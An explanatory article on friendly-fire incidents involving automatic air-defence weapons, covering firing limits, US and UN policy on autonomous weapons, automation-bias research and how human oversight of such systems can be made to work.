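On 25 February 1991, the day of the Dhahran attack, Iraqi forces fired anti-ship missiles at a group of coalition ships off Kuwait. The battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, clouds of reflective strips that draw a missile's radar away from a ship. The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett, set to automatic mode, locked onto the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit Missouri, two to three miles away. A later Pentagon review of incidents involving depleted uranium ammunition recorded no injuries. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi missile with its own missiles.

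The gun may have been working properly. Chaff is designed to look like a target on radar, and Phalanx cannot identify who launched it. The gun fires four rounds in about a twentieth of a second, so nobody could have stopped it between the first shot and the fourth.

A blocked sector towards Missouri would have contained the error if it had moved with the ships. When one ship passes another at 15 metres a second and a distance of 4 km, the direction between them changes by about 13° a minute. A sector set by hand would be out of date almost at once, so the computer has to update it from radar or the data link, and widen it as the last report ages.

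#### The Japanese destroyer Yūgiri, 1996

On 4 June 1996 an American A-6 Intruder was towing a target for gunnery practice west of Hawaii during the multinational RIMPAC exercise. The Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down the aircraft. Both crew members ejected and survived.

Accounts differ on how the gun came to track the aircraft. In one version it locked onto the Intruder from the start, and in another it acquired the target first and then shifted along the tow to the aircraft. Investigators mainly blamed the officer in charge for giving the order to fire before the Intruder had left the area the gun could hit.

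The disputed detail matters to a designer because a check on the track before firing would catch a lock on the wrong object, but not a shift during the burst. A blocked sector around the aircraft would protect it in both cases, if the geometry allows one. If the aircraft is 2 km ahead of its target, the target is 5 km from the ship and both are crossing the ship's view, the aircraft appears about 22° away from the target. But if they are flying straight towards the ship, they lie in the same direction however long the cable is, and no sector can separate them. The exercise then needs a condition that blocks the gun until the aircraft is clear, whatever order the officer gives.

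#### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at the Lohatla training area. According to press reports at the time, 14 were injured. The gun could work under computer control. An army spokesman said soon afterwards that it had appeared to jam and that there had been some kind of explosion before it fired uncontrollably.

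Journalists initially suspected the software and described a runaway robot. A military board of inquiry later blamed a sheared pin in the mechanism that turns the gun. It is unclear from the public accounts why a single pin could have such an effect, or whether maintenance or design was more at fault. The software explanation is still better known, but it has less support.

Whatever made the gun turn, a strong stop on each side of its firing arc could have kept the barrels away from the neighbouring positions. The stop has to be separate from the turning mechanism, or one broken part can disable both. A switch that cuts the firing circuit when the barrels leave the arc gives further protection, because a gun that jams against its stop may still fire. An emergency button would have helped less, because this type of gun fires about 1,100 rounds a minute, or about 18 in the second a person needs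 to react.

### Time windows, permissions and ammunition

A time window allows automatic firing only during a stated period, such as the 20 minutes after a warning. It prevents a crew from leaving the system in automatic mode after the danger has passed. The window should run on a countdown rather than the time of day, because a clock that is wrong by an hour would open the window an hour early or late. When the countdown ends, the system should return to the more restrictive mode and alert the crew. Otherwise, an operator may wait for the system to fire automatically when it no longer can.

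Permission to fire at one object should expire quickly. If no launcher is free until 30 seconds after an operator approves an engagement, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second will have travelled 7.5 km, and it may have turned away or answered IFF. With a ten-second limit, the system would need new approval before firing. Permission should also end if the track merges with another, changes identity or gets a new number. An approval stored only under a track number could pass to a different aircraft if that number is reassigned, as the airliner's first track number was on Vincennes.

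In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, an order to make the launchers ready also served as permission to fire. A safer design has separate settings for readiness and permission to fire, so that setting one does not set the other.

**Ammunition limits** reduce the effect of repeated errors. If Iron Dome had been limited to two interceptors per alarm until a second sensor confirmed a rocket, it would have launched at least eight fewer at gunfire in March 2018. Such a limit does little to protect anyone in the path of the first shots. Even a 75-round limit on a Phalanx burst would still allow one second of firing, and only four rounds hit Missouri.

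### Stopping an interceptor after launch

A shell can't be stopped once fired, but operators can abort many missiles in flight if they notice the mistake in time. An interceptor flying at 1,000 metres a second travels another 2 km if the operator needs two seconds to recognise the error and react. The abort also depends on a radio link, so designers have to decide what the missile does when the link fails. If it continues, operators can no longer stop it, but if it destroys itself, an enemy can defeat the defence by jamming the link.

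Interceptors that miss can be made to destroy themselves. A timer sets off the warhead after the latest moment at which the missile could have met its target. This limits the harm from a wrong intercept point or a failed seeker, unless the missile reaches the ground first, as the diving Patriots filmed in 1991 did. A position limit is better for that case. Safety officers at space launch sites continuously calculate where a rocket would land if its engine stopped, and they destroy the rocket if that point crosses a line around inhabited areas. An interceptor's own computer could apply the same rule, but it would need a position source separate from the one that steers the missile.

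Even a successful self-destruction leaves debris. Pieces that start falling from 5 km take at least 32 seconds to reach the ground. A piece that keeps a forward speed of 100 metres a second travels 3.2 km in that time. Air resistance shortens this distance more for light fragments than for a heavy motor. Some guns on land, including the ground version of Phalanx, fire shells that burst after a set time, so small fragments fall instead of whole shells.

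Two cases in Poland show what can happen when an interceptor comes down intact. On 15 November 2022 a missile killed two men in the village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border. NATO and the Polish government concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile fired at a Russian attack. Ukraine's president at first rejected this, but experts working for Polish prosecutors later identified the missile as Ukrainian. In September 2025, during an incursion by Russian drones, a missile damaged a house in Wyryki without hurting anyone. A Polish minister said that everything pointed to a missile fired by a Polish fighter. According to the newspaper Rzeczpospolita, its guidance had failed, but the safety devices in its fuse had kept the warhead from exploding. Such devices work in the opposite way to self-destruction, because they keep the warhead harmless unless the flight goes as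 planned. A missile with both needs a clear rule for when each applies, since it cannot both explode in the air and reach the ground unarmed.

### The American rule on time and area

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and the department revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires testing to ensure that a weapon completes its engagements within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues. (How much an operator's answer adds is a separate matter.)

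The clause turns a commander's intention into limits that a program can check. A commander who wants a system to defend a port for two hours and out to 10 km can enter both figures, and the system stops or requests input when it reaches either limit. But the directive sets no maximum, so a commander who intends to fire at anything within range, all week, also complies. The system must also detect that it has left the permitted area, and a unit with an incorrect north reference may calculate that it is still inside.

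The directive normally requires senior officials to review a new autonomous weapon before development and again before use. It exempts systems such as Phalanx from this review if an operator supervises them, they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or mass attacks, and they select equipment, not people, as targets. These systems must still meet the requirement on time and area.

The wording may have changed since 2023, so anyone who relies on the clause should check for a newer version. The Pentagon's terms were under discussion in the summer of 2026, when people still disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the Pentagon's definitions.

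### Limits in the UN talks

Governments have discussed similar limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular types of weapon. The convention's expert group already concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's working draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was more detailed:

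| | Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | UN working draft (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A period that matches the commander's intention | States should limit it |
| Area | An area that matches the commander's intention | A limited geographical scope and a defined perimeter |
| Targets | Equipment only, for defensive systems exempt from senior review | Limited types, and military objects only |
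| Number of engagements | No separate limit | States should limit it |
| Stopping | End the engagement or ask the operator | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or another way of making the weapon harmless |
| Force | Policy that binds the US military | None, because it was a draft |

Under the draft, states should also ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement, including through machine learning during use. Any firing limit needs this protection, because software that learns to shrink a blocked sector to improve its results could then fire into areas the limit was meant to exclude.

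Neither text gives figures for its limits, but the draft goes further than the American clause because it also limits the number of engagements. A system limited only in time and area can still fire at every false track that appears within those limits.

#### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The day before, its chair presented a revised draft. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said that part of paragraph 37 essentially kept the 2023 wording, with additions to make it workable. He kept paragraphs 34 to 37 for informal talks that evening because delegations regarded them as a package. The December draft is therefore a guide to what states were discussing, but its limits can't be treated as the agreed text.

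According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability and traceability, and to the design and development of weapons. These omissions matter for firing limits because an assessor can judge a blocked sector only if the gun stops predictably, and designers have to build in the switch that stops it.

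States also disagree about what the remaining words require. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control and sees no convincing case for further restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Austria complained at that meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

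The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, in a way that results in loss of life. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this definition depends on what a system can do, and may cover sensors that only feed data to a weapon. On that reading, Patriot and Phalanx would probably qualify even when their crews choose a manual mode, because both can fire automatically and can hit aircraft with people on board. The December draft had allowed certain types of system to be excluded.

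#### The November 2026 review conference

Support for binding rules grew over the autumn. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the membership. Halfway through the review conference in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

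The CCW decides by consensus, however, so a single state can block a majority. Under one proposal, states would have negotiated a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut on the last night. At about two in the morning of 21 November, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, the word "negotiate" and that phrase had been removed. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open. Løvold openly criticises the outcome, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes it to American and Russian opposition.

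No treaty dedicated to autonomous weapons therefore limits how long, how widely or how often an air defence system may fire by itself. The general laws of war still apply, including the duty to take precautions against harming civilians. The draft is useful as a list of questions to ask about a system, and a buyer can write the answers into a contract without waiting for the negotiations in Geneva to finish.

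### Do fixed limits open gaps under mass attack?

Military planners have a serious objection to these limits. A limit that causes no problems on a quiet day may let a missile through when many arrive together. Suppose 20 missiles arrive within a minute, and the system has to ask an operator about each one. If every answer takes five seconds, the operator can deal with only 12 in that minute, and a system instructed to "stop or ask" would not fire at the other eight.

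An attacker who knows about the blocked sector in the village example can send all 20 missiles through it. The sector spans 11.4°, about 3 per cent of all directions, so fewer than one missile on average would approach through it if the directions were random. The sector may even harm the people it is meant to protect, if it stops the gun from firing at a missile that is about to hit the village.

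Overlapping defences close much of this gap. Suppose a second gun is 2 km to the side of the first. When a missile has passed over the village and is 1 km from the first gun, the directions from the second gun to the missile and to the village are about 30° apart, so the second gun can fire. This arrangement needs more guns, and the two units must share tracks accurately. It also doesn't help the village until the missile has passed it. Shells that burst before they reach the houses reduce that problem, though fragments still fall.

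Limits can also change with the situation. Looser limits are easier to justify during a heavy attack, when alarms are more likely to be right. Commanders can prepare a looser setting in advance, but it needs an expiry time, because a setting that suits a heavy attack is dangerous when most aircraft in the sky are friendly, as they were in 2003.

Some limits help a defence under pressure by saving ammunition. A Phalanx uses 5 per cent of its ammunition for each second it fires at chaff. The Missouri incident took place during a real missile attack, but Jarrett's burst did nothing to stop the attack, so blocking the sector towards the battleship would not have weakened the defence that day. One case cannot show how often this is true, and accident reports are a biased sample because they describe wrong shots far more often than threats that got through a blocked sector.

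The objection is strongest against limits that require an answer from a person for every shot, and against low ammunition limits that the crew cannot raise. A crew under attack should be able to relax these limits under rules set beforehand. The objection is weakest against sectors that protect a ship or building whose position is known, especially where another weapon covers the gap. Someone outside the firing unit should decide whether to relax these sectors, before the attack if possible, because a crew that believes a false track will also believe it has good reason to override the limit.

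## What human operators can catch and what they miss

A person can correct a machine's mistake only if there is time to notice it, decide and act. The time available depends mostly on the threat's speed and how far away the sensors first detect it. A ship's radar first detects a wave-skimming missile when it is about 25 km away, because the Earth's curvature hides it until then. At 250 metres a second, the missile arrives 100 seconds later. An object as fast as a Scud, at 1,700 metres a second, would cover the same distance in about 15 seconds.

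### How much time is left for a decision

The crew cannot use all of those seconds. The system needs some of them to form a track, and the interceptor needs time to fly out and meet the threat at a safe distance:

decision time = (detection distance − closest safe intercept) / speed − tracking time − launch delay − interceptor flight time

Suppose the intercept has to happen at least 5 km away. The system takes five seconds to form a track, the launcher takes one and the interceptor needs five to fly 5 km. A person needs ten seconds to examine the evidence and approve a shot, or three to stop one that already looks wrong. For a threat first seen at 25 km, these invented but plausible figures give:

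| Threat speed | Time until it is 5 km away | Time left for a decision | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m/s | 80 seconds | 69 seconds | Approve each shot |
| 700 m/s | 29 seconds | 18 seconds | Approve, with little to spare |
| 1,000 m/s | 20 seconds | 9 seconds | Only veto |
| 1,700 m/s | 12 seconds | Under 1 second | Neither |

If four missiles arrive together at 700 metres a second, the operator has about four seconds for each, which is enough time to veto an engagement but not to approve one.

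Earlier detection helps far more than faster reactions. If the sensors detect the fastest object in the table at 50 km instead of 25, the decision time rises from under one second to more than 15, enough for a person to approve the shot. A ship's own radar cannot detect a low-flying missile that far away, so the ship depends on an aircraft overhead or on another unit's tracks.

A system with a person in the loop needs the operator's approval to fire, whereas one with a person on the loop can fire unless the operator intervenes. If the operator is distracted or unsure and does not respond, only the second system can fire.

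The table shows the most a person could do with a correct picture of the situation. People on USS Gettysburg had enough time and still fired at their own side.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles over the Red Sea at US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed. Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the carrier's group of ships, which Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking with drones and cruise missiles.

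The Navy published its 152-page investigation a year later, with many passages blacked out. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names three causes: too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake.

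#### A ship that hardly knew its group

Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. Before the deployment, a shortage of supply tankers had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A member of the group's staff told investigators that they had worked through a list of tasks without a chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

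The cruiser also took no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen that evening. Its watch team (the sailors on duty at the consoles) did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. According to Air Force Times, the air wing's plan for defending the group had not reached every unit, and the commander responsible for air defence had not fully approved it. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the cruiser's captain, who called his superiors to object.

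#### How friendly jets became "unknown"

Several sources of information were failing or unavailable when the jets came back:

- **IFF:** the ship's equipment had failed intermittently for weeks. At times it showed old replies, or none from the current encrypted mode.
- **Link 16:** the data link was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. It came back more than two hours before the shots, but investigators still listed a fault in the messages by which friendly aircraft report their own position and identity.
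- **The ship's radar:** the crew had reduced its coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- **The E-2D Hawkeye:** this radar aircraft, which watches the sky for the whole group, had trouble with its own radar.

These four sources were not independent. Helicopters and jets tend to return in the same busy period, and heavy use strains every system at once. If the sources were independent and each were unavailable a tenth of the time, all four would be unavailable together only once in 10,000 occasions.

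The watch also changed while the jets were returning. The new operators did not know that IFF was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025). People on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so they mistook the "unknown" objects on their screens for anti-ship missiles.

Because the crew didn't know about the fault, a missing reply seemed to be stronger evidence of a hostile aircraft than it was. Suppose the crew thinks there is one chance in 11 that an object is hostile, or odds of 1 to 10. If IFF works, hostile aircraft never reply and only 5 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to, so a missing reply multiplies those odds by 20 and raises the probability from 9 to 67 per cent. If the ship's own IFF has failed, friendly aircraft don't appear to reply either, and the probability stays at 9 per cent. Two operators can therefore reason soundly from the same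 screen and reach opposite conclusions if only one of them knows about the fault.

#### Two missiles in about a minute

Gettysburg launched both missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 UTC. At first, the crew of the jet that was hit assumed the missile was chasing a drone. They ejected when they saw it turn towards them. The other jet's pilot switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle while the second missile closed in. It passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

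By 23:25 the carrier group's lawyer had noticed friendly symbols on a track that the group had taken for a missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer supervising the fight for the group's staff, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. The shots were a minute apart, so an order that took that long was too late to help. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

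Accounts differ on why the second missile missed. A few days after the incident, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether the cruiser had switched off the missile's guidance. The Associated Press later wrote that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact, and The Washington Times wrote that the missile "deactivated". The jet's crew saw the motor burn out before the missile passed behind them and fell into the sea, and Business Insider attributes the miss to their decision to outmanoeuvre the missile. A missile of this type can coast and steer after its motor burns out, so burnout alone would not explain the miss. The crew could not have seen whether the ship had sent an abort command.

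Published accounts do not settle whether the ship aborted the missile, and the answer matters for judging the value of a veto. If the ship did abort it, somebody recognised the mistake within seconds and the abort command saved two people. Otherwise, they survived because of their own flying or by luck.

#### The finding against the captain

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", given all the information available to him. He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. The investigators also found that some of the conditions behind his decision were outside his control.

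The investigation found that watch teams across the group had the information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, although Houthi attacks have at times left sailors only seconds to decide (Fortune, 2024). It also found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the shot at the second jet. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess how the risks in the group were adding up.

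The Navy replaced the captain about a month after the incident. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, and the published report does not name him or mention any punishment. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, an official told reporters that those involved could face measures ranging from losing a watch qualification to procedures under military law.

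#### The Aegis corrections

A Navy officer told The War Zone and other media that the problem of getting IFF to work with the rest of Aegis existed "across the board", not just on Gettysburg, and that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region. The Navy has spent over $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis, and has started 15 training initiatives. Officials did not say how much of the money went to the IFF fault or whether every ship now has the correction.

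The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the incident, which is hard to reconcile with its description of IFF and radar malfunctions. The statement may mean only that the launcher and missiles worked properly.

The software and the crew both contributed to the error. The faults removed the "friend" label from the jets, and people then treated its absence as evidence of an enemy. Investigators criticised sailors at several levels for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. They also listed a false belief that IFF and Link 16 were working properly.

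### The losses of 2026

The published evidence does not connect two later, similar-looking American losses to automation. A Kuwaiti fighter was suspected of shooting down three F-15s over Kuwait in March, and CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gave no cause beyond a mistake by "Kuwaiti air defenses".

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the military's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The Pentagon announced at the same time that it would use this term instead of "friendly fire". *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly.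 No published cause for either loss involves an automated error, so neither should count as evidence for or against automatic air defence until investigators publish more.

### What experiments show about automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. People either miss a problem because the machine did not report it (an omission error) or follow the machine's wrong advice when other information contradicts it (a commission error).

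In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to report events that the instruments showed, students using it responded to only 59 per cent of them, while students without it responded correctly to 97 per cent of the same events. Many students with the aid also followed wrong advice that contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable.

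#### Aids that separate friend from enemy

In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001), Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues showed 91 college students 226 pictures of terrain and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students had an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. At every level of reliability, these students were more likely to rely on the aid when it was wrong than to disregard it when it was right. Some of them would have done better to ignore the 60 per cent aid, which was barely more accurate than tossing a coin.

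Telling people how reliable an aid is can help them rely on it appropriately. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009), 24 people used a simulated aid that worked like IFF. It could recognise a friend with a working transponder, and it labelled everyone else "unknown". The half who knew how reliable the aid was adjusted their reliance on it more appropriately than the others did. Gettysburg's operators saw the same ambiguous label but did not know that its reliability had fallen.

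#### Aids that recommend what to do

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman asked 18 people to match targets with the units best placed to attack them. Participants were faster when the automated aids worked correctly. With the more reliable aids, a wrong recommendation reduced accuracy more than a wrong display of information did. The researchers therefore advise designers who cannot guarantee perfect recommendations to let users inspect the underlying data.

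Missile retargeting, which Cummings discusses in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), shows the same trade-off. Operators redirecting missiles in flight have little time to look for evidence against the computer's choice. A single recommendation saves time if it is right, but if it is wrong, operators are less likely to notice than if they had seen a list of options.

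#### Who is most likely to follow the machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a much larger survey experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, and could change their answer after receiving advice attributed to a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice slightly, while people with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also changed with the difficulty of the task and with whether the adviser was described as well tested.

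A short training course that gives operators just enough knowledge to feel comfortable with a system may make them more likely to accept its mistakes.

Even random advice can change people's decisions. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 558 people saw brief images of enemies and civilians in a simulated drone mission. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each participant at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases. Their first decisions were right about 70 per cent of the time, but their final decisions were right only about half the time.

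In *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that explaining a system's recommendations does not reliably reduce misplaced trust in them. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can increase that trust, especially among less experienced users.

### What Hawley found among Patriot crews

After the 2003 shootings, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked why Patriot crews had shown so little vigilance and trusted the system so uncritically. Hawley and his colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory traced the problem to two decisions made long before the war.

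Patriot's designers automated one function after another without working out what was left for people to do. Operators became supervisors, but the equipment and procedures gave them little help in supervising. The Army also taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. Training consisted largely of drills in which the computer's picture was correct, so crews became fast at carrying out steps but got little practice at questioning it.

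Hawley describes air defence as almost a whole day of boredom followed by a minute of panic. People are poor at watching for rare events over many hours, and they have little reason to try when the system hardly ever fails. He argues that supervising automation demands more expertise than operating equipment by hand, because the supervisor must understand both the situation in the air and how the computer's picture of it might be wrong. Armies often assume the opposite and treat automation as a reason to train people less. They also move soldiers to new posts just as those soldiers become experienced.

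His conclusions rest on accident investigations, interviews and years of observing crews, not on controlled experiments, so they can't show how many wrong shots better training would have prevented. Their strength is that they concern trained soldiers using the actual weapon.

### How far the laboratory results apply

The experiments and the accident reports have opposite weaknesses. Most participants in the experiments were students or members of the public who had a few minutes of practice and faced no danger. Trained crews know their equipment better, work in teams and have strong reasons not to kill their colleagues, so they should make fewer mistakes on an ordinary track than a student does with an unfamiliar picture.

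Other differences probably make matters worse in combat. Many of the aids in these experiments were wrong at least one time in ten, so people had many chances to learn that the aids fail. A military system may be wrong once in hundreds or thousands of cases, so operators have far less experience of its failures. They are also tired, and a mistaken refusal to fire could kill everyone on board, whereas a student who hesitates in an experiment loses a few points.

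The laboratory figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a crew will accept a wrong label. If 59 per cent of students catch an event, the rate among radar operators may still differ. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size, because it appears in different tasks and countries and matches what investigators found after real shootings.

### What makes oversight work

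#### Showing the health of the system

An operator needs to know which sources are working before judging what they show. If IFF has a fault, the display should change the label, for example from "unknown" to "unknown, IFF not working", because a warning light on a maintenance panel isn't enough. Each new watch should also have to acknowledge a list of current faults in the system before taking over.

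A crew can test IFF with an aircraft whose identity it already knows. If the ship's own helicopter is overhead with its transponder on and appears as "unknown", the fault may be on the ship. A single test can miss an intermittent fault, so the computer should repeat the check automatically and record how long ago it last received a reply from a known friend.

#### Showing raw data beside the conclusion

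The label "missile" doesn't show why the system chose it, so the screen should also show the object's recent speed, height and course, where the track began, and which of these facts support the classification. On USS Vincennes, the crew believed the aircraft was descending, but the computer had recorded a steady climb. A graph of the aircraft's height over the last minute would have taken a second or two to read.

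More data can also slow people down. An operator with 69 seconds can study a track's history, but when there are only nine seconds, the display should show just the one or two facts that conflict most strongly with the label.

#### Getting independent confirmation

Two operators looking at the same wrong label are likely to make the same mistake. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs using a simulated flight system were as likely as people working alone to miss problems the system didn't report or to follow its wrong advice.

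The carrier near Gettysburg was a better source of information, because people on board were expecting the jets, which were approaching to land. Before firing at an object heading towards the carrier's landing area, the cruiser's crew could have asked on a voice channel whether any aircraft were still in the air. That takes perhaps ten seconds, which is quick enough for a slow cruise missile but not for a fast ballistic one.

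#### Rehearsing the order to stop

American air defence uses different orders to stop an engagement. "Cease fire" means that units launch nothing more at the target, but missiles already in the air may continue. "Hold fire" means that they also try to stop the missiles in flight. Someone who says "cease fire" instead of "hold fire" may let a missile continue towards a friendly aircraft. The Navy also has a code word, "Bittersweet", for suspected friendly fire, but commanders on the Truman recognised the danger too late to use it.

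Crews should practise these orders with a stopwatch, timing from the first warning until the last launcher stops. They should aim to finish in less time than the interval between shots. For the Truman group, that interval was about one minute, and its staff took almost five. The practice should include a noisy radio circuit and a supervisor who misses the first call.

#### Training with deliberate faults

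Operators learn little from rare faults because most of them rarely see one. Suppose a system mislabels one object in 500 and an operator handles 200 simulated engagements a year. The probability that the operator sees no mistakes in a year is 0.998²⁰⁰, or 67 per cent. If instructors insert a fault into one engagement in ten, the same operator sees about 20 faults a year.

*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this approach with 24 people running a simulated industrial plant. Those who experienced occasional failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but some people still followed wrong advice. The results for pairs in Skitka and colleagues' study suggest another limit, because training about automation bias reduced the number of people who followed wrong advice but not the number who missed events that the computer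 did not report. Instructors should therefore include silent failures, such as a friendly label that disappears without an alert, as well as obviously wrong alarms.

#### Giving people the authority to stop

Several people on Gettysburg and elsewhere in its group had reason to doubt that the targets were missiles. In a safe arrangement, only a few people can order a shot, but anyone on watch can stop one without asking permission or being punished for an honest mistake.

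Commanders may object that a nervous sailor could stop a shot that would have saved the ship. A brief automatic pause reduces that risk by holding fire for, for example, ten seconds while the officer in charge checks the track and confirms or cancels the stop. The delay matters little when a threat leaves 69 seconds to respond, but when it leaves nine, the pause would let the missile through. For threats that fast, commanders have to exercise the right to stop the system earlier, when they decide whether to switch on the automatic mode.

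### Is a human veto enough?

Supporters of automatic defence often answer concerns about errors by saying that a person can always stop the system. A veto prevents a wrong shot only if several things happen in sequence:

share of wrong shots stopped = P(enough time) × P(someone notices) × P(that person acts) × P(the order gets through)

Each probability assumes that the steps before it succeeded. With invented figures of 90, 50, 80 and 95 per cent, the veto stops 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 34 per cent of wrong shots. A perfect radio link would increase this to only 36 per cent, while raising the chance that somebody notices from 50 to 90 per cent would increase it to 62 per cent.

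Each of these steps has failed in real incidents. On Gettysburg there was time to catch the mistake, but the people deciding to fire did not notice it, others who suspected it were not the ones giving the order, and calls to stop were not heard or were ignored. The unit that shot down PS752 fired without permission after its message to its commanders was lost, so they had no chance to refuse.

A veto can also block correct shots. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 shots and 10 of them are wrong. An operator who stops half of the wrong shots and 1 per cent of the correct ones will prevent five wrong shots and about ten correct ones. This may still be worthwhile if another weapon can deal with the missiles that get through, but it shows why operators of a very reliable system learn not to interfere, since most of their interventions would be mistakes.

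A near miss does not prove that oversight worked. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake, according to Business Insider. The missiles failed to reach the drone because the ship's radar system malfunctioned. No one had corrected the error, but anyone counting only lost aircraft would record the incident as a success.

Vetoes prevent some wrong shots, and removing them would make a system more dangerous wherever operators have time to use them. But a veto is too weak to be the main protection, and a rule such as Directive 3000.09 that lets a system continue after an operator's answer adds little protection if the operator sees only the system's own conclusion. An assessor should ask for measurements of how many seconds the operator has against each type of threat and how many deliberately inserted errors real crews have caught in that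 time. For threats that leave less than a second, the human decision that matters is the earlier one to switch on the automatic mode, and the person who makes it needs to know what else is flying nearby.

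## Testing, correcting and recording the system

To judge a control, an assessor has to know which danger it should prevent and see the results of a test in which that danger arose.

### From a hazard to a test

Hazard analysis starts from a harmful event, works back to its causes, and then turns each cause into a requirement and a test. Take the hazard "the system fires at a position the target has left". Suppose the interceptor can tolerate a total error of 200 metres, and designers allow timing to cause 50 metres of it. For a target flying at 1,700 metres a second, the largest permitted time error is:

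50 / 1,700 = 0.029 seconds

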